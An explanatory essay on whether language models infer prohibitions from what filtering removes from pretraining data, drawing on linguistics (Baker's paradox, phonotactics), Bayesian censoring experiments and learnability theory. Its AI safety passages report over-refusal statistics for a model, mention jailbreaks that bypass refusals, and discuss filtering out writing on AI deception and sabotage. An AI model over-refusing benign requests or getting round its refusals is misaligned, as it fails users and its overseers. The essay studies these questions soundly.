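# Can a language model learn that something is forbidden from its absence in the training data?

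## The question and the two fields that bear on it

English speakers accept the sentence "The editor was defenestrated by the writer" and reject "One hour was lasted by the meeting", although few can have heard either. *Defenestrate* (to throw out of a window) is a rare verb, and only about one everyday utterance in ten is in the passive. Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, reckon that a given speaker is very unlikely to have encountered its passive, possibly as unlikely as to have encountered the passive of *last*. The passive of *defenestrate* is missing from the speaker's experience by chance, which makes it an accidental gap, and the speaker still considers it possible. The passive of *last* is a systematic gap because a restriction of English rules it out.

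Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now delete some text about weapons, abuse and other dangerous matters before training, in the hope that a model which has never read such text will be safer. It is less clear how the omission affects the model. The model may simply not know how to do something, or it may come to treat the thing as unlikely or as forbidden. Linguists have studied for decades what people infer from absences in the speech around them. More recently, AI safety researchers have trained models on filtered text and measured the results.

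### Baker's paradox

Linguists call the problem of distinguishing the two kinds of gap Baker's paradox, after C. L. Baker, who described it in 1979. His best-known case, which the blog post *Baker's Paradox* (2014) reproduces, concerns verbs of giving and telling. English has both "John told a story to Bill" and "John told Bill a story", and *promise* works the same way. But English has only "John donated a painting to the museum", not "John donated the museum a painting". A child who has noticed the pattern with *tell* and *promise* has good reason to extend it to *donate*, but adults don't use *donate* that way.

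A child who refused every combination they had not yet heard would never learn to speak like an adult. *Preemption versus Entrenchment*, a study of how children learn which verbs fit which constructions, gives the example of a child who has heard "The ball rolled" and "The man rolled the ball". After hearing "The vase broke", the child can produce "Daddy broke the vase" without having heard *break* used that way. Knowing a language is mostly being able to extend patterns in this way. But children also extend patterns too far. *Children Use Statistics and Semantics in the Retreat from Overgeneralization* records children as young as three producing *unhate*, *uncome* and *unsqueeze*, errors they later stop making.

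Why children stop making these errors is hard to explain. Suppose a child has learned a grammar that allows everything English allows, plus "donated the museum a painting". Every sentence the child hears from adults fits both this grammar and the correct one, so further listening will never contradict the mistake. *Baker's Paradox II* (2014) points out that there would be no paradox if adults reliably told children that the *donate* sentence was wrong. But children don't systematically receive this kind of information, which linguists call negative evidence, and it can't fully explain why they stop making such errors.

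The child also can't have been born with the whole answer, because it varies between languages. Leong and Linzen observe that verbs like *cost* and *have*, which resist the passive in English, accept it in Kinyarwanda, where one can say the equivalent of "Two buttons are had by the shirt". Meaning only partly explains which verbs resist the passive. Leong and Linzen's earlier paper, *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules* (2023), repeats a linguist's observation about *match*, *mirror*, *approximate* and *resemble*. The four verbs are interchangeable in the active, but while Kim can be matched, mirrored or approximated by a model in nearly every detail, Kim can't be "resembled" by it.

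The restrictions also vary in strength. For the 2024 paper, Leong and Linzen had 84 American speakers rate sentences on a slider from 0 to 100, with the numbers hidden. Ratings of "Seventeen minutes was lasted by her speech" clustered near 0. When *taken* replaced *lasted*, the ratings spread over the whole scale, and with *required* they split into two groups. Speakers therefore seem to differ in how firmly they infer anything from the absence of these passives.

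Some linguists conclude from puzzles of this type that if children come to know things for which their experience holds no decisive evidence, the knowledge must be partly innate. This is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* calls the most famous and most powerful argument for an inborn grammar. Regier and Gahl (2004) object that it leaves out a source of evidence, since a learner can find out a good deal by noticing which patterns never turn up. When a learner expects a form and it does not appear, its absence is called indirect negative evidence. Bayesian models use probability to calculate exactly how much such an absence should count against the form.

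### How a language model learns

A language model handles text as tokens, short strings of characters that may be words or pieces of words. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, splits *approximated* into *approx* and *imated*. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a model, a computer works through an enormous body of text. At each point it compares the model's prediction with the token that follows, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) to make that token a little more probable. Beam, a model from the AI company Reflection, has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens of text, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). English-speaking children hear between 26 and 91 million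 words by the age of 13, according to estimates that Leong and Linzen cite in their 2023 paper.

During pretraining, a language model is trained on what people wrote, but nobody marks errors for it or gives it a list of what people would never write. This puts it in much the same position as Baker's child. The parallel is imperfect because web text includes a great deal of explicit talk about rules, from grammar guides to criminal codes, so the training data can state a prohibition even where examples of the forbidden thing are missing.

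A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives. It does not reliably answer questions or refuse them. Developers teach it to do both in post-training, first with sample answers and then with reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards some answers over others. A model's tendency to refuse certain requests comes mainly from post-training. For Beam, Reflection gave a model the company's written safety policy and had it draft answers to both harmful and harmless requests. A second model discarded drafts that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Reflection then trained the new model on rewritten versions of the remaining drafts with the policy removed, so that it had to supply the principles itself. In the reinforcement learning that followed, responses to harmful requests passed if they refused or steered elsewhere, and responses to harmless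 requests passed if they answered.

The finished model refused or steered away from 88.9% of harmful requests in Reflection's tests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Much of the shortfall on harmless requests is over-refusal, Anthropic's now-standard term for declining benign requests. Refusal training uses labelled examples of both requests to refuse and requests to answer. If a gap in the pretraining text teaches a prohibition, it must do so without such labels.

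### Pretraining data filtering

Pretraining data filtering means removing chosen material before a model trains on it. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which reports work at Anthropic, describes the usual procedure. A classifier, in that work a small language model, scores every document for harmfulness. The developer discards every document that scores above a chosen threshold and trains a new model from scratch on the rest. A lower threshold removes more dangerous material but also more useful text. Some useful text is lost because the filter discards whole documents, and unwanted passages often sit inside harmless ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explores filtering individual tokens instead.

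One reason to filter pretraining data is to remove harmful material. Researchers have found toxic, abusive and illegal content in common pretraining datasets, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that no developer gains from having child abuse imagery or bioweapon protocols in its corpus. The larger reason is distrust of the alternatives. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place, and users can often bypass it with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat the model's refusals (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, *Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025). Unlearning methods, which try to erase knowledge from a trained model, tend to leave it recoverable or damage other abilities. The problem is worse for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies resistance to such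 tampering as a promising use of filtering.

These arguments concern what a model can do. Chen and colleagues also raise the more ambitious idea of filtering out papers on how AI systems might deceive or sabotage, along with documents that encourage such conduct. They suggest that models trained on the remaining data might be "less capable of such behaviors, and less inclined to engage in them". These are separate results, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

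Several leading developers report some form of filtering. OpenAI was unusually specific in August 2025 about its open-weight gpt-oss models, saying that it had removed harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", and had reused filters built for GPT-4o. The same year, it reported using safety classifiers for GPT-5 to help keep out harmful or sensitive material, including sexual content involving minors. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text "curated and filtered for quality and safety". The *Safety overview* (2026) for that model credits the composition of the pretraining data with part of an improvement in alignment (how well the model's conduct matches what its developers intend), but does not explain what OpenAI changed.

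Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists dataset filtering among its safety measures and mentions pornographic content, violent content and child sexual abuse material. In June 2026, Anthropic briefly described the training data for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, stating that it used several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification". Reflection removed personal data and pornographic and similar content from Beam's corpus, and plans to use detection tailored to individual harms for later models.

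Developers therefore routinely filter training data for safety, but outsiders mostly cannot work out from the published accounts what was removed. When one of these models does badly on a dangerous subject, they usually cannot tell from its published account whether a filter was the cause.

### What a gap can leave in a learner

A gap could leave any of five things behind, and they are easy to confuse because each of them can produce the same silence.

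The absence of a form may provide *no information*. Someone who meets *defenestrate* only in the active may learn nothing from that about its passive, and will then judge the passive only by the general pattern for English verbs. We can recognize this outcome when the learner treats the missing form exactly as it would treat the same form of an invented word. Children who hear a made-up verb in the active will understand and use it in the passive, so they evidently do not take every absence as evidence that a form is forbidden.

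The learner may instead assign the missing thing a *low probability* while still treating it as acceptable. "My aunt keeps eleven pelicans in the laundry" is an unlikely sentence but perfectly good English. It stops being surprising in a story about an aunt who collects seabirds, and one can recognise this outcome by finding a context that has that effect. To score a sentence with a language model, researchers add up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the sentence's tokens and divide by the number of tokens, because longer sentences would otherwise score lower just for their length. Rare words also lower the score, so Leong and Linzen compare the active and passive versions of one sentence, which share nearly all their words.

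Speakers make a *judgement that the form is ill-formed* when they hear "One hour was lasted by the meeting". They understand it at once but still want to correct it to "The meeting lasted one hour", whatever the context. The corresponding sign in a model's scores would be a drop from active to passive that is much steeper for *last* than for ordinary verbs and that persists across different sentences. The judgement doesn't forbid anyone to say the sentence, and a linguist can say it repeatedly without making it English.

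*Ignorance* concerns what a learner can do. A model that has read nothing about growing viruses will be poor at working out why a virus culture failed. It will typically try to answer questions about the subject and get them wrong, and it will score near 25%, the rate expected from guessing, on a four-option multiple-choice test. If it is given the missing material, in the prompt or through further training, it improves without showing reluctance. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) named their study of models trained on filtered data *Deep Ignorance* after this lack of knowledge.

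A *prohibition* can coexist with full knowledge, as when a chemist knows how to make a nerve agent but declines to do it. A model that had learned a prohibition would refuse requests it could carry out. It would still refuse if someone pasted the instructions into the prompt, and it would apply the rule to variants it had not seen before. The most informative test is therefore to supply the missing knowledge, since an ignorant model would then help, while a model with a prohibition would still refuse.

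Counting failures does not separate these last two outcomes. In several of its biology tests, Reflection counts a response as a refusal only if the model explicitly expresses unwillingness, so wrong or incomplete answers do not qualify. On one set of 96 advanced questions, Beam answered 37.9% correctly and refused 4.9%. The remaining 57% or so were neither correct answers nor refusals, so most of Beam's failures could not be read as caution. Ignorance may even interfere with a prohibition. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites findings that removing a subject from pretraining can make correct refusals on that subject harder to obtain. One plausible reason is that a model has to know something about a subject to recognise which requests the rule covers.

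## When absence counts as evidence

Someone who has met a verb two hundred times without meeting its passive has better grounds for thinking the passive impossible than someone who has met the verb only three times. We can calculate the difference with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new data. Suppose a learner is weighing two hypotheses about a verb. The first is that English permits its passive, and speakers use the passive in a tenth of their sentences with that verb. The second is that English bars the passive and nobody uses it. If uses are independent, a permitted verb will go n uses without a passive with probability 0.9^n, and a barred verb will do so with probability 1. A learner who starts out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should therefore, after n uses without a passive, give the bar a probability of 1/(1 + 0.9^n).

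| Uses heard, none passive | Chance of this if English permits the passive | Probability that English bars it | The same, if a known filter deletes all passives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 0.0000000007 | 0.9999999993 | 0.5 |

Three active sentences are weak evidence that a verb is forbidden, because a permitted verb would produce three in a row nearly three-quarters of the time. Twenty give odds of about eight to one, and two hundred give odds of more than a billion to one.

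These figures depend heavily on how often the learner expects to hear the form. If a permitted verb appeared in the passive only once in a hundred uses, 200 uses without a passive would put the probability that it is forbidden at 0.88, about the same as 20 uses did before. *Defenestrate* is a hard case because few people meet it often enough for a missing passive to count as evidence. The result also depends on the starting odds. At the earlier passive rate, a learner who initially believed that one verb in a hundred resists the passive would put the probability at only 0.08 after 20 uses, although 200 would still make the learner nearly certain.

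Now suppose a filter deletes every passive sentence containing this verb from the learner's text. The learner will then see the verb only in the active, whether or not the passive is permitted. If the learner takes the filter into account, the missing passives favour neither hypothesis, and the probability stays at one half however much text it reads. A learner that didn't know about the filter would keep computing 0.9^n, and after 200 uses it would be almost certain that the verb was barred from the passive, even if it wasn't.

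A learner who knows about the filter might still infer something from how much it removed. If the original text contained 200 uses of the verb and only 180 remain, speakers evidently do use the passive. But the learner would need the original count, which a filter's output does not normally include.

### The survivor function

Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, put this reasoning into a general form. They describe censoring with a survivor function S(d), which equals 1 if an observation d can reach the learner and 0 if the selection process blocks it. For a learner who knows S, the probability of a hypothesis h after seeing d is

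P(h | d, S) ∝ S(d) × P(d | h) × P(h),

where P(h) is the probability of h beforehand, P(d | h) is the probability of the observation if h is true, and the sign ∝ means "proportional to". The factor S(d) does nothing by itself here, because it equals 1 for everything the learner sees, whichever hypothesis is true. Censoring makes a difference only if P(d | h) is the probability of d *among the cases that could have got through*. One obtains this by dividing the original probability by the total probability of all surviving cases. In the verb example, a permitted verb is active with probability 0.9, and active sentences are also the only ones that survive. So the corrected probability is 0.9/0.9 = 1, the same as for a barred verb.

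Real filters miss things, and Hayes and his co-authors note that S(d) could also take values between 0 and 1. Suppose the filter catches nine passives in ten. Passives then make up about 1.1% of the surviving sentences of a permitted verb, and a learner that sees 200 of those sentences has roughly an 89% chance of meeting at least one passive, which would show that English permits the form. If none appears, the probability that English forbids the form rises to 0.90. Absence can therefore be evidence of a ban even after filtering, provided the filter lets some passives through.

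Hsu and Griffiths (2016), in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, describe two common assumptions a learner of grammar can make about the source of its data. Under *strong sampling*, the learner assumes its sentences are a sample from the language itself, in which each form appears about as often as speakers use it. A form's absence then counts as indirect negative evidence. Under *weak sampling*, the learner assumes nothing about how the sentences were chosen and learns only which of them are correct. A form's absence is then uninformative, and the learner has to judge the form by how similar forms behave.

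In terms of the survivor function, weak sampling means that S(d) = 1 for every possible item, good or bad, and strong sampling means that S(d) = 1 only for members of the category being learned. Absences are more informative under strong sampling, even though fewer items get through, because a permissive grammar has to spread its probability over everything it allows. If it allows two equally common word orders and a stricter grammar allows only one of them, ten sentences in that one order are 1,024 times as probable under the strict grammar. Under weak sampling, the learner only has to predict whether each sentence is correct, and both grammars predict all ten correctly.

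### Identical sentences, different verdicts

Hsu and Griffiths tested whether people switch between these assumptions. They taught adults an invented language while cartoon animals acted out the meaning of each sentence. Every sentence had a subject, an object and a verb such as *gund* or *semz*, and only the word order could make it wrong. The first experiment used four verbs. One was correct in two orders, and two were correct in one order each. The fourth, the verb of interest, appeared 18 times in one correct order and six times in an incorrect one. It never appeared in a third order, which was correct for two of the other three verbs.

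All 22 participants saw the same 96 sentences and learned which 72 were grammatical. For half of them, a cartoon adult labelled as always correct spoke the grammatical sentences and a cartoon child labelled as always incorrect spoke the others, which was meant to encourage strong sampling. The other half saw the sentences without a speaker, guessed whether each was grammatical and were then told whether they were right. Participants who had heard the speakers overwhelmingly rejected the verb in the word order they had never seen it used in, while most of those who had guessed accepted it.

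The pattern held in two larger experiments. One, with 50 people, added another verb that was correct in two orders and included a warning to everyone that such verbs might exist, in case the first language had led people to expect restrictions. The other, with 80 people, replaced the word-order rules with rules about which words could contract.

When participants in the first experiment had to describe new scenes themselves, both groups mostly avoided the missing order. Even in the feedback group, where most people considered it correct, only 20% of the sentences they produced with that verb used it, and the difference between the groups was not significant. Those participants had learned that the form had a low probability without judging it ill-formed. Anyone who had recorded only what people produced would have missed the difference in their judgements. (In the contraction experiment,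 where participants chose between two forms on the screen, the feedback group did choose the missing form more often.)

Some of the effect may have come from the people who had listened to speakers being stricter in general. They accepted the verb they had seen in both orders only about 70% of the time, while the feedback group always accepted it. Still, their extra reluctance was greater for the missing form than for the other forms. The incorrect sentences they heard from the child may also have contributed. When Hsu and Griffiths ran a version of the speaker condition without such sentences, the difference was in the same direction but only marginally significant. All the participants were adults, so we don't know whether children are as flexible.

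### Birds, rocks and mines

Hayes, Banner and their colleagues found a similar sensitivity outside language. They asked 100 undergraduates to imagine they were scientists finding out which animals on an unexplored island had "plaxium blood". Everyone saw 20 small birds, all with plaxium. Half were told that the expedition could sample only small birds because it was short of time and money (category sampling). The other half were told that the sample included only animals that had tested positive for plaxium (property sampling). In the first case, the expedition's limits explain why there are no lizards in the sample. In the second, lizards with plaxium would have passed the test, so their absence suggests that lizards don't have it.

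Participants then estimated how many out of ten sparrows, pigeons, owls, ostriches, mice and lizards would have plaxium. Estimates were lower under property sampling. The results were about 14 times more likely if the selection method had an effect than if it had none (a Bayes factor of about 14).

Half the participants in each condition also saw five other animals that lacked plaxium, including a crow, a squirrel and a frog. This explicit negative evidence sharply reduced the estimates of people told about category sampling. It had no clear effect on those told about property sampling, presumably because they had already inferred much the same thing from the absence of such animals.

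The arithmetic for the verb also predicts that the selection method matters more as the sample grows. In the next experiment, 225 people online learned about rocks on an imaginary planet from a robot. For some, the robot's claw was too small for large rocks, and for others, it had a camera that picked out rocks containing plaxium. In both cases it found only small rocks with plaxium. After two rocks, the groups did not clearly differ in what they thought about large ones. After six, the Bayes factor for a difference exceeded 2,700, and after twelve, it exceeded 10,000.

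People were much worse at accounting for how common the missing items were. If large rocks are rare on the planet, a camera will seldom find one whether or not they contain plaxium, so their absence should count for less. Hayes, Banner and colleagues tested 789 participants with a ratio of six to one between common and rare sizes, and found no clear sign that people adjusted for this when interpreting the sampling method. Three variations of the experiment found no clear sign of it either. People adjusted only in a study of 423 participants, after the researchers had raised the ratio to about 25 to one and shown it in side-by-side columns of rocks.

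Hsu, Horng and colleagues (2017), in *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, had more success with a game resembling Minesweeper, in which the frequencies were also easy to see. Players inspected some locations in an area and judged whether it had been cleared of mines. If one location in five normally hides a mine, ten empty ones in a row would occur by chance about 11% of the time. If one in fifty does, the same run would occur about 82% of the time, so it is very weak evidence that the area has been cleared. In two experiments that varied how expected an absence was, people judged whether it was a coincidence or a real pattern in a way consistent with a simple Bayesian model.

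The same considerations apply to everyday arguments. Hayes, Banner and colleagues discuss earlier research by Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, in which people were more convinced that a drug had no toxic side effects when fifty tests had found none than when only one had. People also gave more weight to tests that were likely to detect such effects. The completeness of the source matters too. A web page's absence from Google's index, which should contain nearly everything, is some evidence that the page doesn't exist, while its absence from one's own bookmarks is almost no evidence.

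What people infer from a sample also depends strongly on whether they think someone chose it to illustrate a concept or drew it at random, according to *The Dog that Didn't Bark*, a 2023 review of this research. Suppose people learn that hawks have some property, and then that eagles have it too. Hayes, Banner and colleagues report that the second example can widen their guesses about which other animals have the property if they think it came up by chance, but narrow them if they think a helpful teacher chose it, since a teacher who wanted to show that all birds have the property would be unlikely to pick two birds of prey.

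### When nobody mentions the filter

In these experiments the researchers explained the selection process and usually gave participants a quiz to check that they had understood it. Outside the laboratory, a learner may not know that anything is missing. *Changing your mind about the data* (Hayes, Pham and colleagues, 2024) included a group of 50 people who saw the plaxium birds without being told how they had been collected. This group was meant to show which sampling method people assume by default, but its ratings did not clearly match either one. Hsu and Griffiths suspect that people learning a language assume strong sampling by default, because participants in earlier studies drew conclusions from missing forms when told only that they would learn from example sentences.

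More encouragingly, the same 2024 study found that people can reinterpret a gap they have already seen, provided somebody tells them how it came about. Among 281 people, it made little difference whether they learned the sampling method before or after seeing the birds. In a later experiment, the researchers announced a mix-up over which robot had collected the sample, and participants revised their conclusions to fit the new account.

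It is less clear whether people can detect censoring unaided. In *Censor Detection*, Hayes, Connor Desai and Kemp (2021) showed people a sample of online ratings for a new restaurant and asked them to draw the distribution of a larger set, sometimes telling them that some ratings might have been removed. Participants tended to fill in missing ratings where the sample was sparse, for instance where it had few one-star reviews, or where its shape didn't match what they expected. In a 2023 paper also called *Censor Detection*, Connor Desai and colleagues again found that people combined the sample with their prior expectations. For some distributions, a model that averaged the two described people's answers better than a Bayesian one. People seem to notice a gap when they already have a fairly definite idea of what should fill it, which someone new to a subject lacks.

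Knowing about a filter isn't always enough to correct for it either. In *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), participants estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them more numbers, favouring those on the side they had guessed. In one round the six numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90, which average 110. Participants who guessed "above" saw only the first four, which average 130. They had passed a test on the selection rule, so they could have inferred that the two missing numbers were below 100, counted each as 70 (the mean of 50, 70 and 90) and arrived at 110. Their median answer was 120, compared with 110 in a group that saw the two 70s on the screen.

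Across three versions of the task, 51 of 224 participants most often answered as though the hidden numbers did not exist. Feedback on earlier rounds did not help, but a short reminder to think about the numbers they could not see cut this neglect by about half. Enke concludes that for many people the unseen numbers never came to mind. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* reports a similar effect in bets on companies. Participants saw successful firms whose founders were either all college dropouts or all graduates, and then bet on a new firm. They acknowledged that the examples were biased, but those who had seen dropouts were still 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a dropout's firm.

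In *Biased Judgment in Censored Environments*, Feiler, Tong and Larrick studied a type of censoring that managers often face, in which a limit hides how far a value went beyond it. For example, a shop that sells out records only the stock it had, not how many more customers wanted to buy. They report that people rely too heavily on the figures they see. Feiler (2012), in *Managerial Decision Making in Censored Environments*, found that this error leads managers to underestimate demand, and that more frequent censoring made the error larger and did not make people more suspicious of the figures they saw.

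### What positive examples can settle

All the Bayesian calculations above rely on an expected frequency for permitted forms. In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked what a learner could achieve without one. In Gold's model, the learner knows a collection of possible languages, one of which is the target. It receives sentences from the target language one at a time, in any order and with any number of repetitions, as long as every sentence in the target language eventually appears. After each sentence, the learner names a language from the collection. It has identified the target "in the limit" if, from some point on, it names the right language every time.

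In a series of languages made of laughter, the first contains only "ha", the second contains "ha" and "haha", the third adds "hahaha", and so on. One more language contains laughs of every length. An opponent who controls the order of the sentences can defeat any learner. The opponent repeats "ha" until the learner names the first language, as it eventually must in case that is the target. The opponent then repeats "haha" until the learner names the second language, then moves on to "hahaha". If this continues forever, every laugh appears, so the target is the unlimited language, but the learner has changed its answer infinitely often. A learner that settled on the unlimited language early to avoid this would be stuck, like Baker's child, if the target were one of the smaller languages.

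*Why Code, Why Now* (2026) gives Gold's general result that a learner with only positive examples can't identify the target in any collection that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language. In 1980, Dana Angluin found the exact condition under which positive examples are enough. Roughly, every language in the collection must have a finite "tell-tale" set of sentences that no smaller language in the collection also contains. Negative examples make the laughter problem easy. Once the learner is told that "hahahaha" is not allowed, only three languages remain, and it can decide between them by waiting to see which laughs turn up.

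Assumptions about frequency can help in a similar way. Gold's opponent may hold back "hahahaha" for a billion sentences, but real speakers have no reason to. Suppose speakers of the unlimited language use each length half as often as the length before, so that one laugh in eight is longer than "hahaha". The chance that 20 laughs contain none that long is (7/8)^20, or 7%, and over 200 laughs it is negligible. For this reason, Hsu and Griffiths argue that accounts of language acquisition that ignore how sentences are sampled may be too pessimistic. The learner still needs a reasonable idea of the frequencies, because if permitted forms can be arbitrarily rare, no fixed amount of text is enough to rule out a missing form. A filter is also more like Gold's opponent than like a speaker, and it is harsher in one respect, because it can withhold permitted sentences forever, while the opponent must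 eventually release them all.

A speaker may not need to identify the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, required only that an algorithm eventually produce new sentences that all belong to the target language. They proved that this is possible for every countable collection of infinite languages, meaning any collection whose members can be numbered in a list.

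As examples arrive, their algorithm considers more of the list and discards any language that lacks one of the examples. A remaining language is critical if every remaining language earlier on the list contains it, and the algorithm produces a new sentence from the last critical language it has found. The target is never discarded, because it contains every example. Any earlier language that does not contain the whole target will eventually lack an example and be discarded. Once all such languages are gone, the target is critical. From then on, the last critical language is either the target or a subset of it, so every new sentence is correct.

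The algorithm avoids errors by keeping to part of the language, and it may leave out much of what is permitted. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that a tradeoff between correctness and breadth is unavoidable in general. A generator that never produces a certain form may therefore have no information on whether the form is permitted. *Flood and Harvest* (2026), in a survey of results, reports that negative examples restore breadth, and that without them a generator can in general achieve full breadth only for collections of languages that meet Angluin's condition. It also reports that unlimited feedback increases what a generator can achieve, but a finite amount does not.

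Later work lets the opponent withhold some sentences permanently, which brings the theory closer to data filtering. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, showed that an algorithm can still generate correct sentences for every countable collection, even when it sees only an infinite part of the target. But according to *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025), algorithms that must choose a language from the list and generate from it can fail when a single sentence is missing. Suppose two languages share infinitely many sentences and each has one extra sentence. If the opponent withholds the true language's extra sentence, the data are the same whichever language is true. An algorithm can still safely generate shared sentences, but whichever language it names may include a sentence that is forbidden in the true one.

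A guarantee that errors eventually stop also doesn't tell us when they will stop. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) considers languages that contain everything except a finite set of forbidden examples. An algorithm can succeed on this collection by going down a list of all possible examples, because it will eventually pass the last forbidden one. But after any number of steps, there is a language in the collection that forbids everything the algorithm has produced so far. Even once the algorithm stops making mistakes, it has not identified which examples were forbidden.

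## Accidental and systematic gaps in sound patterns

English has neither "blick" nor "bnick", but speakers accept "blick" as a possible English word and reject "bnick", as Noam Chomsky and Morris Halle observed in 1965. "Blick" is an accidental gap and "bnick" a systematic one, although speakers have never heard either word.

Hayes and Wilson (2008), in *A Maximum Entropy Model of Phonotactics and Phonotactic Learning*, recount why Chomsky and Halle thought this hard to explain. (Bruce Hayes, a linguist, is not the Hayes of the plaxium experiments.) Phonotactics is the set of restrictions on how a language combines sounds. A learner who knows *brick* might conclude that only *r* can fill the gap in "b_ick", or that any consonant between an initial stop (*p, t, k, b, d* or *g*) and a vowel must be *l* or *r*. Both rules fit the learner's data and exclude "bnick", but the first also excludes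 "blick". Speakers evidently learn something more like the second.

People's judgements of made-up words also come in degrees. Pimentel, Roark and Cotterell (2020), in *Phonotactic Complexity and its Trade-offs*, note that people typically rate "bwick" as worse than "blick" but better than "bnick".

### How many words should there have been?

The Bayesian calculations for verbs needed an expected frequency for the missing form. With sounds, one can estimate that frequency from how common the individual sounds are. Hayes and Wilson used a pronouncing dictionary to count the ways English words begin, leaving out exotic cases such as the *sf* of *sphere*. About 6,400 of the words on their list begin with exactly two consonants. Of these, 532 have *b* as the first consonant and 109 have *n* as the second. If the two positions were independent, *bn* would begin about nine words (532 × 109 / 6,400).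 The same calculation for some other beginnings gives the following figures.

| Beginning | Words expected | Words found |
|---|---|---|
| *bl* | 114 | 213 |
| *thm* (*th* as in *thin*) | 1 | 0 |
| *bn* | 9 | 0 |
| any consonant except *s*, then *m* or *n* | 140 | 0 |
| *sr* | 830 | 0 |

The observed/expected ratio is the number found divided by the number expected. It is nearly 2 for *bl* and zero for everything else in the table, but some of the zeros are more informative than others. The chance of finding no words by luck is 37% for *thm*, where one is expected, but less than one in 8,000 for *bn*. Hayes and Wilson therefore replace the plain ratio with a cautious upper estimate of its true value. This estimate is 0.22 when none of ten expected cases are found, and 0.002 when none of a thousand are.

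The fourth row shows how grouping sounds together helps a learner. The absence of *thm* is weak evidence by itself that it is forbidden. But *thm* belongs to a much larger group of missing word beginnings, which also includes *bn*, *km* and *gn* (the *g* in *gnat* is silent). Together these should have supplied about 140 words, so a learner who notices that the whole group is missing can rule out *thm* as well.

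Counting pairs one at a time can also rank missing sequences wrongly. By that method, *sr* is the most surprising absence in the table, and the absence of *mb* is not surprising, because none of the listed words begins with *m* and another consonant, so the expected number is zero. Yet English speakers think "srip" would make a better word than "mbip", as Linzen and Gallagher (2017) report in *Rapid generalization in phonotactic learning*. They point out that *sr* closely resembles *sl* and *shr*, which English has, while no English word begins with anything much like *mb*. People apparently judge a missing sequence partly by how closely it resembles sequences that exist in their language.

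### A learner that builds its own restrictions

Hayes and Wilson wrote a program that discovers such restrictions from a list of words. It receives no examples of bad words, but it starts with a table of features, which are properties of sounds such as whether the vocal cords vibrate or air escapes through the nose. Features group sounds into classes, such as the nasals, which include *m* and *n*. A constraint bans a sequence of classes.

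Each constraint has a weight w, which is zero or more. If c(x) is the number of times a possible word x breaks a constraint, the probability of the word is

p(x) ∝ exp(−Σ w·c(x)),

where the sum runs over all the constraints. Hayes and Wilson illustrate this with two constraints, one against starting with a vowel (weight 3) and one against ending with a consonant (weight 2). "Ta" breaks neither and gets exp(0) = 1. "Tat" breaks the second and gets exp(−2), or 0.14, while "a" breaks the first and gets exp(−3), or 0.05. "At" breaks both, and its value of exp(−5) is only 0.007. To turn these values into probabilities, one divides each by the total for all possible words. This kind of model is called a maximum-entropy model because its probabilities are as evenly spread as the constraints allow.

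The program chooses the weights that make the words on its list as probable as possible. Probabilities must add up to 1, so raising them for listed words lowers them for other words, particularly those that break the constraints. The program compares how often the listed words break each constraint with how often its current grammar predicts they should. If violations are rarer than predicted, it increases that constraint's weight. The problem has a single optimum, so the program can't get stuck on a second-best solution.

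Without a penalty, the weight of a constraint that no word breaks would keep growing, so the method penalises large weights. The effect can be calculated for a single constraint against a rare combination. If the list should have contained ten violations but contains none, Hayes and Wilson's penalty leads to a weight of about 1.7, which makes words that break the constraint about six times less probable, a mild dispreference. If it should have contained a thousand, the weight is about 5.2 and those words become about 190 times less probable, which is close to a ban.

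The harder task is choosing the constraints, since there are about 3.5 million candidates for English word beginnings alone. The program starts with no constraints and a strict limit on the observed/expected ratio. Among the constraints that meet the limit, it adds the shortest, breaking ties in favor of the one that covers more sounds. It then adjusts all the weights, recalculates the expected counts and looks for another constraint. When no more constraints qualify, it relaxes the limit. Recalculating matters because one constraint can explain many gaps. For example, once the program has a constraint against nasals after any consonant but *s*, the expected number of words with *bn* is very low, so a separate constraint against *bn* would add little.

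The preference for general constraints is essential because the grammar that best fits a word list has constraints so detailed that they ban every other word. Hayes and Wilson reject that grammar because it would exclude "blick".

The observed/expected ratio in the 2008 program can exaggerate a ban when a sound is confined to certain positions, as Gouskova and Gallagher (2019) explain in *Inducing nonlocal constraints from baseline phonotactics*. In English, for example, *ng* can't begin a syllable and *h* can't end one. A count that ignores position would predict some syllables like "ngah", so their absence would suggest a ban on *ng* followed by *h*, although the separate limits on the two sounds already explain it. Later versions of the program instead measure a constraint's gain, which is how much more probable the word list becomes when the constraint joins the existing grammar, and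 add the constraint only if the gain exceeds a threshold.

### The missing sequences of Quechua

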